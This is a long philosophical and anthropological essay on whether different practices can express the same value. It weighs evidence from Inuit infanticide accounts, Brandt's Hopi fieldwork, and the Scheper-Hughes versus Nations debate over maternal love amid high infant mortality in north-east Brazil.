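# Moral change and value continuity: whether different practices can express the same values

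## What it means for two practices to express one value

Value continuity means that a value persists when a practice changes, or that two different practices express the same value. A value here is something that a person or group treats as worth caring about and as a reason to act, such as a child's welfare. A practice is a socially recognised way of acting, such as burial or lending at interest. Historians, anthropologists and politicians all make claims of continuity. For example, they might say that a family paying for a nursing home acts from the same duty to parents as a family that once mourned for three years, or that a modern court and an eighteenth-century congress believe in the same equality. Some of these claims are true, but others rest on surface resemblance, where the words, gestures or rules are the same but what the value requires of people is different.

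Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in debates about moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. Relativists start from the variety of human customs. Their critics often reply that customs vary much more than values do, but to support this they need evidence that two different customs express one value.

The best-known early example comes from Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920). Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their fathers' dead bodies. The Greeks, who burned their dead, said that no price would. As they listened through interpreters, Darius then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what would make them willing to burn a father. The Callatiae cried out that he should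 not mention so horrid an act.

On a popular reading, both peoples honour a dead father and differ only over which treatment honours him. Herodotus instead used the story to show that Cambyses, an earlier Persian king who mocked other people's rites, must have been insane, because any nation free to choose among all customs would choose its own. He ended with a line from the poet Pindar, that custom is lord of all. He does not report why the Callatiae ate their parents or why burning appalled them. Perhaps they thought that fire destroyed a father and that eating kept him in the family, in which case the popular reading is right. But they would have cried out just as loudly if they feared an angry ghost or believed that a corpse would defile the fire. Both peoples plainly cared a great deal about what happened to a father's body, but it is a conjecture that they cared for the same reason.

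### Scarcity and the Inuit examples

*The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels, 1999) gives the standard modern argument that practices can differ while values agree. Rachels argues that a society's customs come from its values together with its beliefs and physical conditions, so a strange custom need not come from a strange value. He uses this point to question the premise that cultures have different moral codes, from which some people infer that morality contains no objective truth. He also argues that the inference is invalid, since societies have disagreed about the shape of the earth too, and that is a matter of objective fact.

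Rachels's main illustration is the killing of infants and old people among Inuit groups in the Arctic. (Like most of the older literature, he calls them "Eskimos", which many people now regard as derogatory.) The explorer Knud Rasmussen met a woman who had borne 20 children and killed 10 of them at birth. Parents could kill infants at their own discretion and without stigma, and they killed girls more often than boys. Families left old people in the snow when they became too feeble to contribute. To outsiders this looked like a low regard for life.

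Rachels explains the infanticide by the burden of raising an infant. Inuit mothers nursed a child for four years or more, so one mother could feed few children even in good times. The family moved constantly in search of food, and a mother could carry only one baby in her parka while she travelled and worked. Parents killed girls more often because men did the hunting and many hunters died young. Rachels quotes an estimate that without female infanticide the average local group would have had about one and a half times as many women as food-producing men. Killing was also a last resort, since childless couples gladly adopted babies whose parents could not keep them. He concludes that Inuit parents had no less affection for their children than other parents, and that "life forces upon them choices that we do not have to make".

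Rachels's argument depends on the claim that an Inuit family would protect its babies whenever conditions allowed. The adoptions are some evidence for this. A group that gave up infanticide when food became plentiful would be better evidence, but Rachels does not describe one. He also argues that every society must care for its young, because human infants need years of care and a group that did not provide it would die out. This shows only that surviving groups raise enough children. A group could do so while caring little for its daughters, or while valuing children purely as future hunters.

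The demographic evidence is weaker than Rachels's account suggests. Some researchers inferred from sex ratios in census data that certain groups killed as many as 66% of their newborn girls, and some ethnographers concluded that these groups were heading for extinction. *Infanticide and fertility among Eskimos*, a computer simulation from 1980, indicated that a population could lose 30% of its girls to infanticide and survive, partly because a mother who stops nursing conceives again sooner. *Environment and sex ratios among Alaska Natives* (Hamilton, Seyfrit and Bellinger 1997) found that the available data for Alaska point to a higher death rate among adult women, rather than infanticide, as the cause of the surplus of men. These findings don't undermine direct reports such as Rasmussen's, but they do mean that researchers can't infer the frequency of infanticide from census data alone.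 Frequency matters because a rare act of desperation needs less explaining than a custom of killing most daughters.

There is better testimony about the treatment of the aged. In *Netsilik Eskimo*, Rasmussen describes a case he called heartless, which he came across during his enquiries of 1921–24 among the Netsilik of the Canadian Arctic. An old woman named Kigtaq could not keep up when her daughter's household moved camp, and she often slept out on the midwinter ice in a thin inner jacket. Rasmussen asked whether people thought this was wicked. Samik, one of the Netsilik, answered that nobody wished harm to the old, since they might all be old one day. Kigtaq's son-in-law Arfeq had been unlucky in hunting and could barely find furs for his wife and children. He had only two dogs, so he had to help pull the sledge. If he went back for Kigtaq at night, he would miss the morning's hunt at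 the seals' breathing holes, and his children would starve. Some neighbours still thought he should dress her better or let her ride on the sledge.

Samik gives the same explanation as Rachels, and his account is valuable evidence because he lived with the practice. But he also gives reasons beyond scarcity. He says a man must attend to his wife and children first because they are more closely related to him and have their lives before them, while a worn-out woman has no future. By custom, old people who can do no more "help death to take them", partly to spare their relatives trouble. Kigtaq had not done this, and people told Rasmussen that life was still sweet to her. A family in a rich country might rank its members in the same order and never have occasion to find out. Or it might think that a mother's claim equals a child's, in which case the hard winter exposed a difference in values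 that plenty would have hidden. Rasmussen's interview leaves both possibilities open.

Reports from elsewhere in the Arctic add reasons that have little to do with hunger. Birket-Smith, in *Caribou Eskimo*, wrote that pious children had a duty to help parents who had decided to die. In a 1914 account of Labrador, reprinted in the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, Ernest Hawkes wrote that people treated the aged with great respect and took their word as final. He also wrote that they put old people to death when life had become a burden, usually at the old person's wish, as "a proof of devotion". *Eskimo of Diomede Island*, also in the archive, describes a son on that Bering Strait island stabbing his father at the father's direction. A relative always did the killing there, so that nobody could suspect a blood feud.

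It is hard to say how typical any of this was. *Arctic Indigenous Cultures*, the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's overview of the early accounts, cites one observer who found suicide extremely rare among the Copper Inuit and another who doubted that the Aleut were prone to it. The anthropologist Asen Balikci argued in 1970 that the Netsilik suicides came largely from the upheavals of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when migration and firearms disrupted the old ways of hunting. *Suicide Among the Inuit of Canada*, by Kirmayer, Fletcher and Boothroyd, discusses the elder who dies willingly for the good of the group under the heading of a "myth of easy suicide". Outsiders wrote nearly all the early reports. The record supports the conclusion that some families in some groups killed infants and abandoned or killed the old, often in desperate conditions, and that several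 of them described killing a parent as care, but not that there was a single Inuit custom with a single cause.

### Where the difference can lie

Rachels's argument works by moving a difference out of people's values and into something else. There are two main places to move it to.

The same value can lead to different practices when circumstances differ. *The Narrowing Circle* gives the example of the United States, which has executed nobody for treason in decades, although people still spy for foreign powers. The essay attributes this to the country's security rather than to growing mercy. It has two friendly neighbours, an ocean on either side and the world's strongest military, so a traitor can do it little harm. It did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, but they had been convicted of nuclear espionage, and nuclear war was the one thing that threatened the country's existence. If the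 essay is right, a return of the danger will bring back the executions, and neither the halt nor the return will reflect a change in values.

People who share a value can also act differently because their factual beliefs differ. Rachels imagines a poor society that refuses to eat cows because its members think that a dead grandmother's soul may live in one. Their beef-eating neighbours agree with them that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother. The most famous example comes from *Mere Christianity* (Lewis, 1952). A man had argued to C. S. Lewis that moral standards must change, since the English were executing witches three hundred years earlier. Lewis replied that the executions stopped because people no longer believed in witches. If they still believed that some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill, they would want those neighbours put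 to death. He added that we wouldn't call a man humane for setting no mousetraps if he believed there were no mice in his house.

Lewis's test is a good one. He asks what people today would do if they still believed in witches, but he answers too quickly. A person who opposes executing ordinary murderers would presumably also oppose executing murderers who killed by magic. For such a person, two things have changed since the seventeenth century, the belief about witches and the view of what the state may do to the guilty, and the mousetrap comparison accounts only for the first.

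The same test helps with the Arctic cases. On St Lawrence Island, south of the Bering Strait, an informant in the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive recalled that he and his father had both been ill, and that his father had hanged himself, perhaps thinking that his death would make his son well. A parent in any society who was sure of this might well do the same, so the belief explains nearly all of what the father did.

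Any difference between two practices that circumstances and beliefs don't explain is a difference in values. Such differences can take several forms, and much confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish them.

A value's moral content is what it requires, permits and forbids, towards whom, and for what reason. In Hawkes's account of Labrador, devotion to a parent could require a son to end his father's life when the father asked. Many people today would say that devotion forbids this, even when the parent asks. If the Labrador son acted because he expected his father to go on to a better place, the difference may come from belief, and Lewis's test might resolve it. If he acted because he thought a father's considered wish binds a son, whatever comes after death, and a son today thinks no wish could bind him to kill his father, they give "devotion" different moral content.

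Scope is the set of beings to whom people take a value to apply. Rachels argues that every society must prohibit murder, because people who could kill one another freely would never feel secure. They would retreat into smaller groups whose members they could trust, and each of those groups would then be a society with a rule against murder. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that a group needs a rule protecting its own members, and it leaves open whether the rule's scope includes outsiders.

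Scope can also shrink. *The Narrowing Circle* gives the examples of gods, sacred places, ancestors and graves, which ancient peoples treated as having serious claims on them and which most modern people do not. Accounts of moral progress usually leave these out, on the ground that gods do not exist and so nobody has excluded them. That may be fair for gods, as in Lewis's point about witches. The argument is weaker for graves, which everyone agrees exist, and for the dead, because people can agree on every biological fact about them and still disagree about whether the living owe them anything.

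Rank is the weight that a value has when it conflicts with others. David Wong, a relativist who thinks that several different moralities can be true, holds that these moralities often share values such as individual rights and social utility but give them different priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats his view as the most sophisticated form of relativism so far. Differences in rank are the easiest to miss because they show only when two values conflict. Two families may both love their children and their parents, and talk about both in the same terms for generations. But if there is only enough food for the children or the parents, one family may feed the children and the other the parents.

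Two groups can therefore agree on part of a value, such as its scope and most of its content, but rank it differently. Whether they share the value often has no yes-or-no answer, so it is usually better to ask which of these features they share.

### Fundamental disagreement and Brandt's test

A fundamental disagreement is a moral disagreement that would remain if both sides agreed on all the facts and understood the act in the same way. The American philosopher Richard Brandt held that a disagreement can be shown to be fundamental only if the two appraisals are incompatible "even when there is mutual agreement" about the nature of the act, as the encyclopedia entry *Ethical Relativism* puts it. Agreement on the act's consequences is not enough because, as the psychologist Karl Duncker argued, the same outward act can mean different things in different societies.

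This is hard to do in the field, because a fieldworker has to find an act that both groups understand in the same way but judge differently, think of every belief that might explain the difference, and rule those beliefs out. Brandt tried it among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in 1954. In his best-known case, Hopi children caught birds and kept them on strings as toys. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long, but adults did not object. Brandt expected most white Americans to disapprove. He looked for a belief that would account for the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or are compensated in a later life, but found none. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he concluded that Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes in ways that their non-moral beliefs could not explain.

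Brandt's study is careful but open to doubt. Failing to find a belief does not prove that none exists, particularly when informants have never had to put their reasons into words. Some of Brandt's informants complained that his questions were hard, and the idea that an ethical question might have no right answer amazed them. Michele Moody-Adams, who criticised the study in 1997, doubted that a researcher could establish that two peoples see an act in the same way. White Americans' own disagreement about the suffering of small animals also complicates the comparison, since many of them hunted and fished for sport in the 1950s. If the attitudes Brandt recorded were basic, the disagreement seems to be about how much that suffering weighs against a child's amusement, which would be a difference of rank, or whether it counts at all, which would be a difference of scope.

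A later attempt used better data but had similar problems. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many of the South's early settlers came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for quick retaliation helped deter cattle theft. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argued that Northerners and Southerners need not disagree about any facts here, and tentatively concluded that their moral difference could therefore plausibly persist under ideal conditions. But David Brink and others consider a lack of systematic reflection a defect even when people have their facts right, and nobody knows what either group would think after reflecting at length.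 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, confident estimates are premature until philosophers settle which influences on moral belief are distortions, and they still disagree about emotion.

Both relativists and those who claim that two practices express the same value bear a burden of proof. Scarcity or belief could explain almost any custom, so a merely possible explanation is not enough. To show that the Inuit and their critics share a value, Rachels needs his explanation to be the best one available, just as Brandt needed to rule out every rival to his. Without evidence of that kind, the right conclusion about most pairs of practices is that nobody yet knows whether they share a value.

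### Broad and narrow descriptions

Whether two practices share a value also depends on how the value is described, a difficulty that runs through the whole subject and that better fieldwork would not remove. Almost any two practices share a value if it is described abstractly enough. The Greeks and the Callatiae both treated the dead properly, and a witch-hunter and a defence lawyer both protect the community from wrongs. With a narrow enough description, almost no two practices share a value. The Greeks valued cremating their fathers, for example, and the Callatiae did not. Someone who wants to find continuity can therefore nearly always do so by describing the value more abstractly, and an opponent can deny it by describing the value more narrowly.

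The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued against emotivism, the theory that moral judgements express feelings and that a person could in principle have moral feelings about anything. She compared moral words with "rude". The concept of rudeness has criteria, so not just any behaviour can count as rude, and a speaker who ignores the criteria has misunderstood the concept. In the same way, she argued, not just anything can count as a virtue, an obligation or courage. If so, moral disagreement must have limits.

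The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism sets out the reply as a dilemma about a warrior and a pacifist. If courage means facing a difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, nearly everybody values it, including the warrior and the pacifist, but the two will call quite different acts courageous, so their agreement has little substance. If courage instead means what Aristotle had in mind, the virtue of a man who faces death in battle, the two agree on which acts are courageous, but the pacifist denies that those acts are worth admiring. They disagree under either definition, and the choice of definition only determines whether they disagree about what courage is or about whether to value it.

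A defender of Foot can answer that the choice is too stark, and that people everywhere value courage within fairly significant limits, somewhere between the two definitions. This is an empirical claim, and we could test it by asking the warrior about a stretcher-bearer who refuses to carry a weapon and walks into gunfire to fetch the wounded. If he calls that brave for the same reason the pacifist does, then he admires more than fighting, and their ideas of courage share some content. If he sees only a man who will not fight, they share little more than the word. The cases people refuse to count, and their reasons for refusing, show what a value includes better than a definition does. Foot herself later made a partial concession. She came to hold that shared concepts and human nature make some moral judgements objectively true, such as the wrongness of the Nazi attempt to exterminate the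 Jews, while others may be true only by the standards of one society.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, argued from the conditions of translation that different peoples must agree on most matters. Suppose a translator renders a word in an unfamiliar language as "tree", then finds that on this translation its speakers believe many false things about trees. As these errors accumulate, the translator should suspect that the word probably means something else. Davidson concluded that we can understand people only by interpreting them as agreeing with us on most matters, and that disagreement makes sense only against that background. He took this to hold for moral words too. If he is right, no translator could ever report a people with radically different values, because the evidence for the difference would always be better evidence of a mistranslation.

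The main objection is that moral words may be less like "tree", which refers to something people can observe, and more like "amusing", which concerns how people react. Reactions vary, and a translator who learns that a foreign audience laughs at different things does not conclude that their word for "funny" means something else. If "good" and "wrong" are similar to "amusing" in this way, two groups can disagree widely about morality even when their moral words are translated correctly. Davidson rejected the distinction and applied his argument to evaluations as well as descriptions. Other critics accept the argument only for a few very basic evaluations.

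Even readers who accept Davidson's argument should use it carefully here. If translators must assume agreement before they can translate "courage" or "devotion", the agreement found in their translations comes partly from the translators themselves. Hawkes's phrase "a proof of devotion" is English, and English readers supply much of what devotion involves. The phrase is some evidence that Labrador families had a value close to the one English speakers have in mind, but the choice of word is not a separate discovery.

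Alasdair MacIntyre raised the opposite worry. In *A Short History of Ethics* (1966) he held that moral concepts change as social life changes. He deliberately avoided saying "because social life changes", which would suggest that society and its moral concepts are separate things and that one causes changes in the other. On his view, the concepts are part of what makes a form of social life what it is. His main example is the Greek word *agathos*, which in later Greek meant roughly "good". In Homer it described a nobleman who filled his role well by being brave, clever and kingly. MacIntyre argued that calling a man *agathos* while denying him those qualities would have been a contradiction in Homeric Greek, whereas an English speaker can call a man good but neither brave nor clever. When the society of warrior kings broke up, the word was no longer tied to that role, and people began to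 argue about what it meant. A historian who traced "the Greek value of goodness" through those centuries by following the word would therefore sometimes mistake a shared word for a shared value.

The philosopher J. David Velleman has since taken a related thought further. He argues that communities construct the types of action available to their members, so two communities may have no act in common to disagree about. In its extreme form, this view would rule out nearly all value continuity across cultures. It would also rule out most fundamental disagreement, because Brandt's condition requires both sides to be judging the same act. But the practice of historians counts against the extreme form. MacIntyre explained *agathos* to readers who never lived in Homeric society, and they can follow him. He later argued that a person can sometimes come to see, by an effort of imagination, that a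 rival moral tradition is rationally superior to their own, even when the two lack a common measure. That would be impossible if outsiders could not understand a society's concepts.

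## Mothers' love where many infants die

Rachels held that Inuit parents who killed a newborn loved their children as much as other parents do, but he had only explorers' reports to rely on. The evidence from north-east Brazil is much better. Two anthropologists, working in the same decade and a few hundred kilometres apart, interviewed poor mothers there about the deaths of their infants. Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued that a mother who expects many of her babies to die becomes attached to each one late, and that some babies die partly because of this delay. Marilyn Nations argued that such mothers love their babies from the start and that custom hides their grief. Both describe much of the same behaviour, so their dispute is a good test of how much behaviour can reveal about love.

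### The Alto do Cruzeiro

Scheper-Hughes (2013), in *No More Angel-Babies on the Alto*, recalls arriving in December 1964 at the Alto do Cruzeiro, a hillside shantytown in the sugar town of Timbaúba in Pernambuco. Her earlier writing calls the town Bom Jesus da Mata. The huts had no water, electricity or sanitation. She worked there for about two years as a health volunteer, immunising children, attending births and treating infections, and later returned as an anthropologist. In *“Hambre” y comportamientos sociales*, a critique of her work, Lygia Sigaud puts the later fieldwork at 14 months, spread over 1982 to 1989.

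Scheper-Hughes found from local records that the town had about 152 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1987. This was roughly twice the average for the north-east, though less than half the town's rate in 1965. Nearly nine in ten of the child deaths were in the poorest districts. Scheper-Hughes (1984), in *Infant mortality and infant care*, analysed the reproductive histories of 72 women on the Alto, who had lost a total of 251 children under the age of five. Most of these children died of diarrhoea and other infections. Many of the mothers depended on powdered milk, partly because they had to leave their babies at home while they worked.

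Some of the mothers' responses disturbed Scheper-Hughes more than the numbers did. In *(M)Other Love*, a chapter of her book *Death Without Weeping* (1992), she writes that it was easy enough to rescue a baby from diarrhoea with sugar, salt and water, but harder to enlist the help of a mother who had decided that her baby was ill-fated. Some babies recovered in the clinic, went home and died before Scheper-Hughes could visit. She learned to ask a mother first whether the child was worth keeping, and to keep her distance if the mother said no.

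*Mother love* (Scheper-Hughes, 1994) describes the signs that worried parents. Some babies were small, pale and passive, sucked weakly and hardly cried. Others had fits or came out in purple blotches. Mothers called these conditions "child sickness" and feared that a survivor would be mad, mute, epileptic or paralysed. They knew that medical treatment existed. A woman named Rosália agreed that a treated baby could live, "but we do not treat it", she added, because she saw no use in saving a baby who would be left too damaged.

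The neglect did not look like cruelty. Mothers on the Alto did not hit babies, and they spoke of sick ones with pity. Many of the neglected babies were clean and combed and smelled of talcum powder.

Scheper-Hughes's longest account is of her neighbour Lordes. In 1966 Lordes had just given birth to a healthy son and was ignoring her older boy, Zezinho, who lay starving on a piece of cardboard under her hammock. Scheper-Hughes took him to the crèche where she worked. The women there laughed at her, told her a baby who wants to die will die, and warned her it was wrong to fight with death. She force-fed him anyway, and he lived. When she came back in 1982, he was 17 and his mother's favourite, her "arms and legs". Five years later she found Lordes mad with grief because a jealous man had murdered Zezinho.

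### What Scheper-Hughes claims and what she denies

Scheper-Hughes's central claim is that mother love "as we conceptualize it" is "attenuated and delayed" where mothers cannot firmly expect a child to survive (quoted in Lasco 2015). She thinks the causation runs both ways. After repeated deaths, a mother learns to hold back, and her baby then gets less food and attention and is more likely to die. She first called this pattern "selective neglect" and later "mortal neglect".

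She denies that mother love is absent or deficient on the Alto and that the mothers are to blame, though readers often take her to have said both. She says that mother love there follows a different course, growing slowly once the risk of loss seems to have passed, and she traces the mothers' neglect of some children to the country's neglect of them. Her publisher, the University of California Press, calls mother love "something of a bourgeois myth" in its website summary, which is stronger than anything in her chapter. She describes a town devoted to Our Lady of Sorrows, the Virgin mourning her grown son, and mothers who say they live only for their grown children.

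But Scheper-Hughes also denies that the mothers were secretly heartbroken. She writes that she often saw indifference rather than numbness or shock. A traumatised woman, she argues, does not shrug and say cheerfully that it is better for the baby to die than for "either you or me". She also rejects the idea that love for a newborn is natural in the sense of developing the same way in every woman. She holds that societies produce mother love everywhere, including in places where it begins at birth.

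A mother's love can be attenuated without being deficient if the two descriptions apply to different ages of the child. Over a lifetime the Alto mother loves her children as fiercely as any mother, but for the first months she feels little for a baby who may not survive. Mothers spoke of such babies as visitors. On this reading, the difference is mainly one of scope. Loving a child requires much the same of a mother in Timbaúba as in Toronto, but in Timbaúba a mother's love does not yet cover a child who has not shown that it will live.

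Lordes's story supports this only in part. She told Scheper-Hughes that she had wanted both boys to die, but she also said it was the only time in her life when she had no energy for anything. She was 18, Zezinho's father had abused her, and she was living in a shack without a roof. That sounds at least as much like depression as like a local custom of waiting to love. Her own childhood is also evidence against such a custom. Food was scarce then too, and an illness had left her barely able to swallow. Her godmother begged spoonfuls of fine flour from an employer every day to make her a custard, and coaxed her into eating roasted corn one kernel at a time.

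### The reply from Ceará

Nations did her fieldwork between 1979 and 1989 in six poor communities in Ceará, a state north-west of Pernambuco. In 1988 she and Linda-Anne Rebhun published a long rebuttal, *Angels With Wet Wings Won't Fly*. They argued that poor women in the north-east were the victims of any neglect, not the ones responsible for it. Sick babies died at home, they said, because hospitals were far away and expensive, and staff often treated the poor with contempt. They attributed the mothers' composure to folk Catholicism. They also objected to the word "neglect" because it implies an intention to harm.

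Part of the quarrel was about translation. People in both states said that babies died *à míngua*, which Scheper-Hughes explains as dying from slow and gradual neglect. Nations (2008), in *Infant death and interpretive violence in Northeast Brazil*, replies that the phrase just means "for want of." An informant had told her and Rebhun that the poor die *à míngua* in a hammock because no doctor is there, and that this does not mean nobody cares about the baby. Another mother said that her son died *à míngua* because politicians had done nothing. The phrase may have had different connotations in Pernambuco, where women also used it of being abandoned by a lover, but in neither state was a mother admitting fault by saying that her baby died this way.

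For the 2008 article, Nations selected from her earlier interviews 45 mothers' accounts of the deaths of 56 children. The mothers offered 174 explanations, of which about 38% were diseases and 24% were bad or abusive treatment by hospital staff. No mother mentioned her own neglect or detachment. Many described desperate efforts to get help. Nazaré tried four times to have her daughter admitted to hospital. Rita, eight months pregnant, struggled to Fortaleza, the state capital, with her sick ten-month-old daughter while cars sped past. Her husband gave up his job and moved to the city, where he fed the child a bottle every night until she died.

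*Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa, 2015) adds cases from a slightly larger set of 58 accounts. Fathers sold the bicycles they rode to work, and mothers sold their sewing machines to buy medicine. A woman named Fatima slept standing up in a hospital corridor to be near her daughter.

These efforts are good evidence of love because they required such sacrifice. A mother who only wanted to satisfy her neighbours would not sell the machine she earned her living with. That no mother confessed to neglect is much weaker evidence, since few people would tell an interviewer they had let a child die. The choice of sample is also a problem. Nations and her colleagues describe the 58 accounts as coming from grieving mothers, so it isn't surprising that all of them show grief. A mother who felt little might have had no story to tell or might not have wanted to tell one.

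Nations also uses Scheper-Hughes's own figures to argue against her. Of the 251 deaths in the 1984 article, mothers attributed 175 to gastroenteritis and other natural causes, and only 36 to child sickness, the diagnosis that Scheper-Hughes links most closely to neglect. Nations concludes that neglect could explain fewer than 15% of the deaths. This does not follow, because a mother whose baby died of diarrhoea after she stopped giving it water would truthfully name diarrhoea as the cause. The figures do show that the mothers themselves blamed germs and hunger far more than fate. Scheper-Hughes admitted that she had become "bored" with how concrete their answers were, which Nations rightly considers a poor reason for looking past them.

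Infant deaths in the north-east fell from 97 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2010. Nations and colleagues point out that nobody ran a campaign to change mothers' attitudes in those years, while oral rehydration and better health care reached the poor. They argue that if neglectful mothers had caused many of the deaths, the number of such mothers would also have had to fall. But Scheper-Hughes would expect their number to fall. On her account, mothers hold back because babies die, so they should stop once clean water and clinics keep babies alive, even without a campaign. The decline is evidence against a fixed culture of neglect, which she never claimed, and fits both her theory and that of Nations.

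Evidence from other researchers is mixed. In a study of 127 infant deaths in Ceará, which Nations and colleagues cite, 27 mothers had thought their babies doomed and refused to put them in hospital. A smaller study of 16 bereaved mothers in Belo Horizonte, in the south-east, found no fatalism about child death. Nations and colleagues conclude that "a community-wide tendency to neglect never existed" in the north-east. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that most of the mothers they interviewed fought hard for their children. A minority, perhaps a sizeable one on the Alto in the worst years, could still have given up on some babies early. Andrea Caprara, a commentator on the article, adds that Pernambuco had a long history of sugar plantations and slavery while Ceará was cattle country, and that nobody can now say how much this affected mothers in the two places.

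### What dry eyes can show

Scheper-Hughes reported that few mothers on the Alto wept for a dead infant and that other women scolded those who did. Children carried the coffin to the cemetery. This was part of her evidence that mothers had formed only a weak attachment to the baby.

In Ceará the same scene had a different explanation. Men and children went to burials, and mothers stayed at home. More than half of the informants of Nations and colleagues had heard people say that a mother should not attend her child's funeral. The custom dates back to at least 1853, when two British travellers noted that Brazilian women did not go to funerals and that parents of a dead child did not wear mourning clothes, because they were sure the child was in heaven. People believed that a dead infant becomes an angel and has to fly to heaven, and that a mother's tears harm the child by wetting its wings.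 One father drank and wept for his son until he dreamed three nights in a row that the boy was begging him to stop so that he could go to heaven.

Behaviour is evidence that a feeling is absent only if people who had the feeling would behave differently. Where all mothers stay away from the burial, an observer can't infer from a mother's absence whether she loved her child. Maya Mayblin, another anthropologist of the region, agrees in her comment on *Cumbered Cries* that Scheper-Hughes misread the funerals, though she doubts that such errors discredit the whole argument.

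Dry eyes are a little more informative, because a rule against crying does not always stop it. But Scheper-Hughes also reports the belief about wet wings from the Alto, along with another, that tears make the dark road to heaven slippery. The two anthropologists therefore agree that there was a rule but disagree about what lay behind it. The rule is some evidence for Nations's view, since people seldom forbid what nobody is tempted to do. However, a rule that women hear from childhood may change what they feel as well as what they show. Scheper-Hughes rejects the idea that a natural private grief lies beneath a learned public calm, so it would be wrong to assume such a grief in order to refute her.

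The claim that these mothers grieved also risks becoming impossible to test. Women in Ceará spoke of "crying inside", with tears that fall inward. If not weeping counts as grief held in, just as weeping counts as grief, no observation could count against grief. Nations and her colleagues partly avoid this problem by describing what mothers did when nobody was watching. Maria de Fátima's doctor told her to burn her dead baby's blankets, but she put them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry. Other women kept clothes, crocheted hats and vaccination cards for decades. Neither custom nor the hope of approval explains these acts, since the custom was to get rid of such things.

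Many of these examples, however, don't test Scheper-Hughes's claim, because the children were too old. One mother who still cried had lost a girl who could talk. Scheper-Hughes never doubted that mothers mourned children they had come to know, and Lordes's grief for Zezinho is her own best example. Evidence about delayed attachment has to come from the deaths of very young babies. The best case is Socorro, who had dreamed about her first daughter for months before the birth. The baby died so suddenly that Socorro never held her. She stayed at home weeping, could not bear to hear a neighbour's baby cry, and had a recurring dream about the funeral, which she had not attended. Her attachment was not delayed, but this was her first child, and she had not yet learned to expect a death. A woman who had already buried five children might have felt differently, so the argument needs a comparison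 with such women.

Neither anthropologist compared these mothers with mothers who could expect their babies to live. Parents everywhere may become more attached to a child as they get to know it. Showing that high mortality delays attachment would require knowing how long it takes when mortality is low.

### Guinea-Bissau

The anthropologist Jónína Einarsdóttir examined Scheper-Hughes's hypothesis in a place where it should hold if it holds generally. Between 1993 and 1998 she did fieldwork among the Papel of Biombo, a region of Guinea-Bissau in West Africa where about a third of children died before the age of five. Her book *Tired of Weeping* (2004) reports that mothers there did not neglect their children as a way of coping, and that they grieved deeply for those who died, however many they had already lost.

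Some of what Einarsdóttir heard and saw resembles what *Death Without Weeping* describes. People said that another child could replace a dead infant, attributed deaths to fate, and paid close attention to whether a newborn was lively. After several deaths, a family might give the next baby a special name in the hope of saving its life. Einarsdóttir regards all of these as ordinary human responses to adversity that are weak evidence of how much a mother loves. People in rich countries also commonly comfort a bereaved woman by telling her that she will have another child.

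Her findings are strong evidence against a general law that frequent death weakens a mother's attachment, but weaker evidence about the Alto, because Scheper-Hughes explicitly said she was making no universal claim. If Papel mothers lost many children and still grieved for them, mortality alone cannot explain what happened in Timbaúba. The rest would have to be explained by other things in the lives of women like Lordes, such as men who left, work that kept them from their babies, and hunger.

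Grief and infanticide could also coexist. The Papel suspected that certain infants, especially those with severe impairments, were spirits and not human children, and families sometimes killed an infant they judged to be a spirit. Lewis's point about witches applies here, because people who truly believed that an infant was not a child would not think that love for children required them to protect it. But caring for an impaired child is also a heavy burden for a poor family, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the belief led to the killing or made a hard decision bearable.

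### Parents in early modern Europe

Historians had argued over a similar hypothesis before this fieldwork appeared in print. In *Centuries of Childhood*, published in French in 1960, Philippe Ariès argued that medieval Europeans had little idea of childhood as a separate stage of life. Too many children died, he thought, for parents to let themselves become very attached to them. He quoted the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who wrote that he had lost two or three infants with regret but without great sorrow. But Ariès warned that lacking an idea of childhood is different from lacking affection for children.

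Lawrence Stone went further in *The Family, Sex and Marriage in England 1500–1800* (1977). He argued that when so many children died, parents had to limit their emotional involvement to stay sane, and that warm family life spread only from the late seventeenth century, starting among the better-off. Edward Shorter, also writing in the 1970s, claimed that mothers in the past had viewed the happiness of infants under two "with indifference".

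The evidence for these views was largely how parents behaved. Well-off families sent babies away to wet nurses, who were poor, badly paid and notorious for the number of infants who died in their care. Other parents left babies at foundling homes or quietened them with opium syrups. These practices killed children, but a family might choose a country nurse because it believed city air was worse, and a destitute mother might choose a foundling home because she thought it was her baby's only chance. One cannot infer indifference from these choices without knowing what the parents expected to happen.

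In *(M)Other Love*, Scheper-Hughes rejects the idea that mother love is a modern invention and says that historians who hold this view exaggerate differences. But she also thinks most historians treated coolness towards children only as an effect of high mortality, a way for parents to protect themselves against loss, and overlooked how far it could also cause deaths.

Linda Pollock replied to Ariès and Stone in *Forgotten Children* (1983). She thought they and their followers had relied too much on sermons, advice books, paintings and law, which show what people preached or admired rather than how parents behaved at home. She read more than 400 diaries and autobiographies, written in Britain and America between 1500 and 1900, for what parents and children wrote about births, illness, discipline and death. She found that nearly all of the parents wanted their children, worried when they were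 ill and grieved when they died, and that brutal discipline was the exception. Above all, she found no century in which indifference gave way to grief, since parents in the 1600s mourned as parents in the 1800s did.

Individual diaries complicate this summary. Ralph Josselin, a clergyman in Essex, lost a ten-day-old son in 1648. He wrote that the baby was the youngest and "our affections not so wonted unto it". Two years later his daughter Mary died at the age of eight, and he called her "a bundle of sweetnes" and mourned her at length. The first entry, read alone, resembles accounts from the Alto, but Josselin had watched over the baby through its short illness, and his entry on Mary suggests only that he knew her far better. Like Montaigne's remark, the first entry is evidence of a smaller grief for a newborn, not of indifference, much less neglect.

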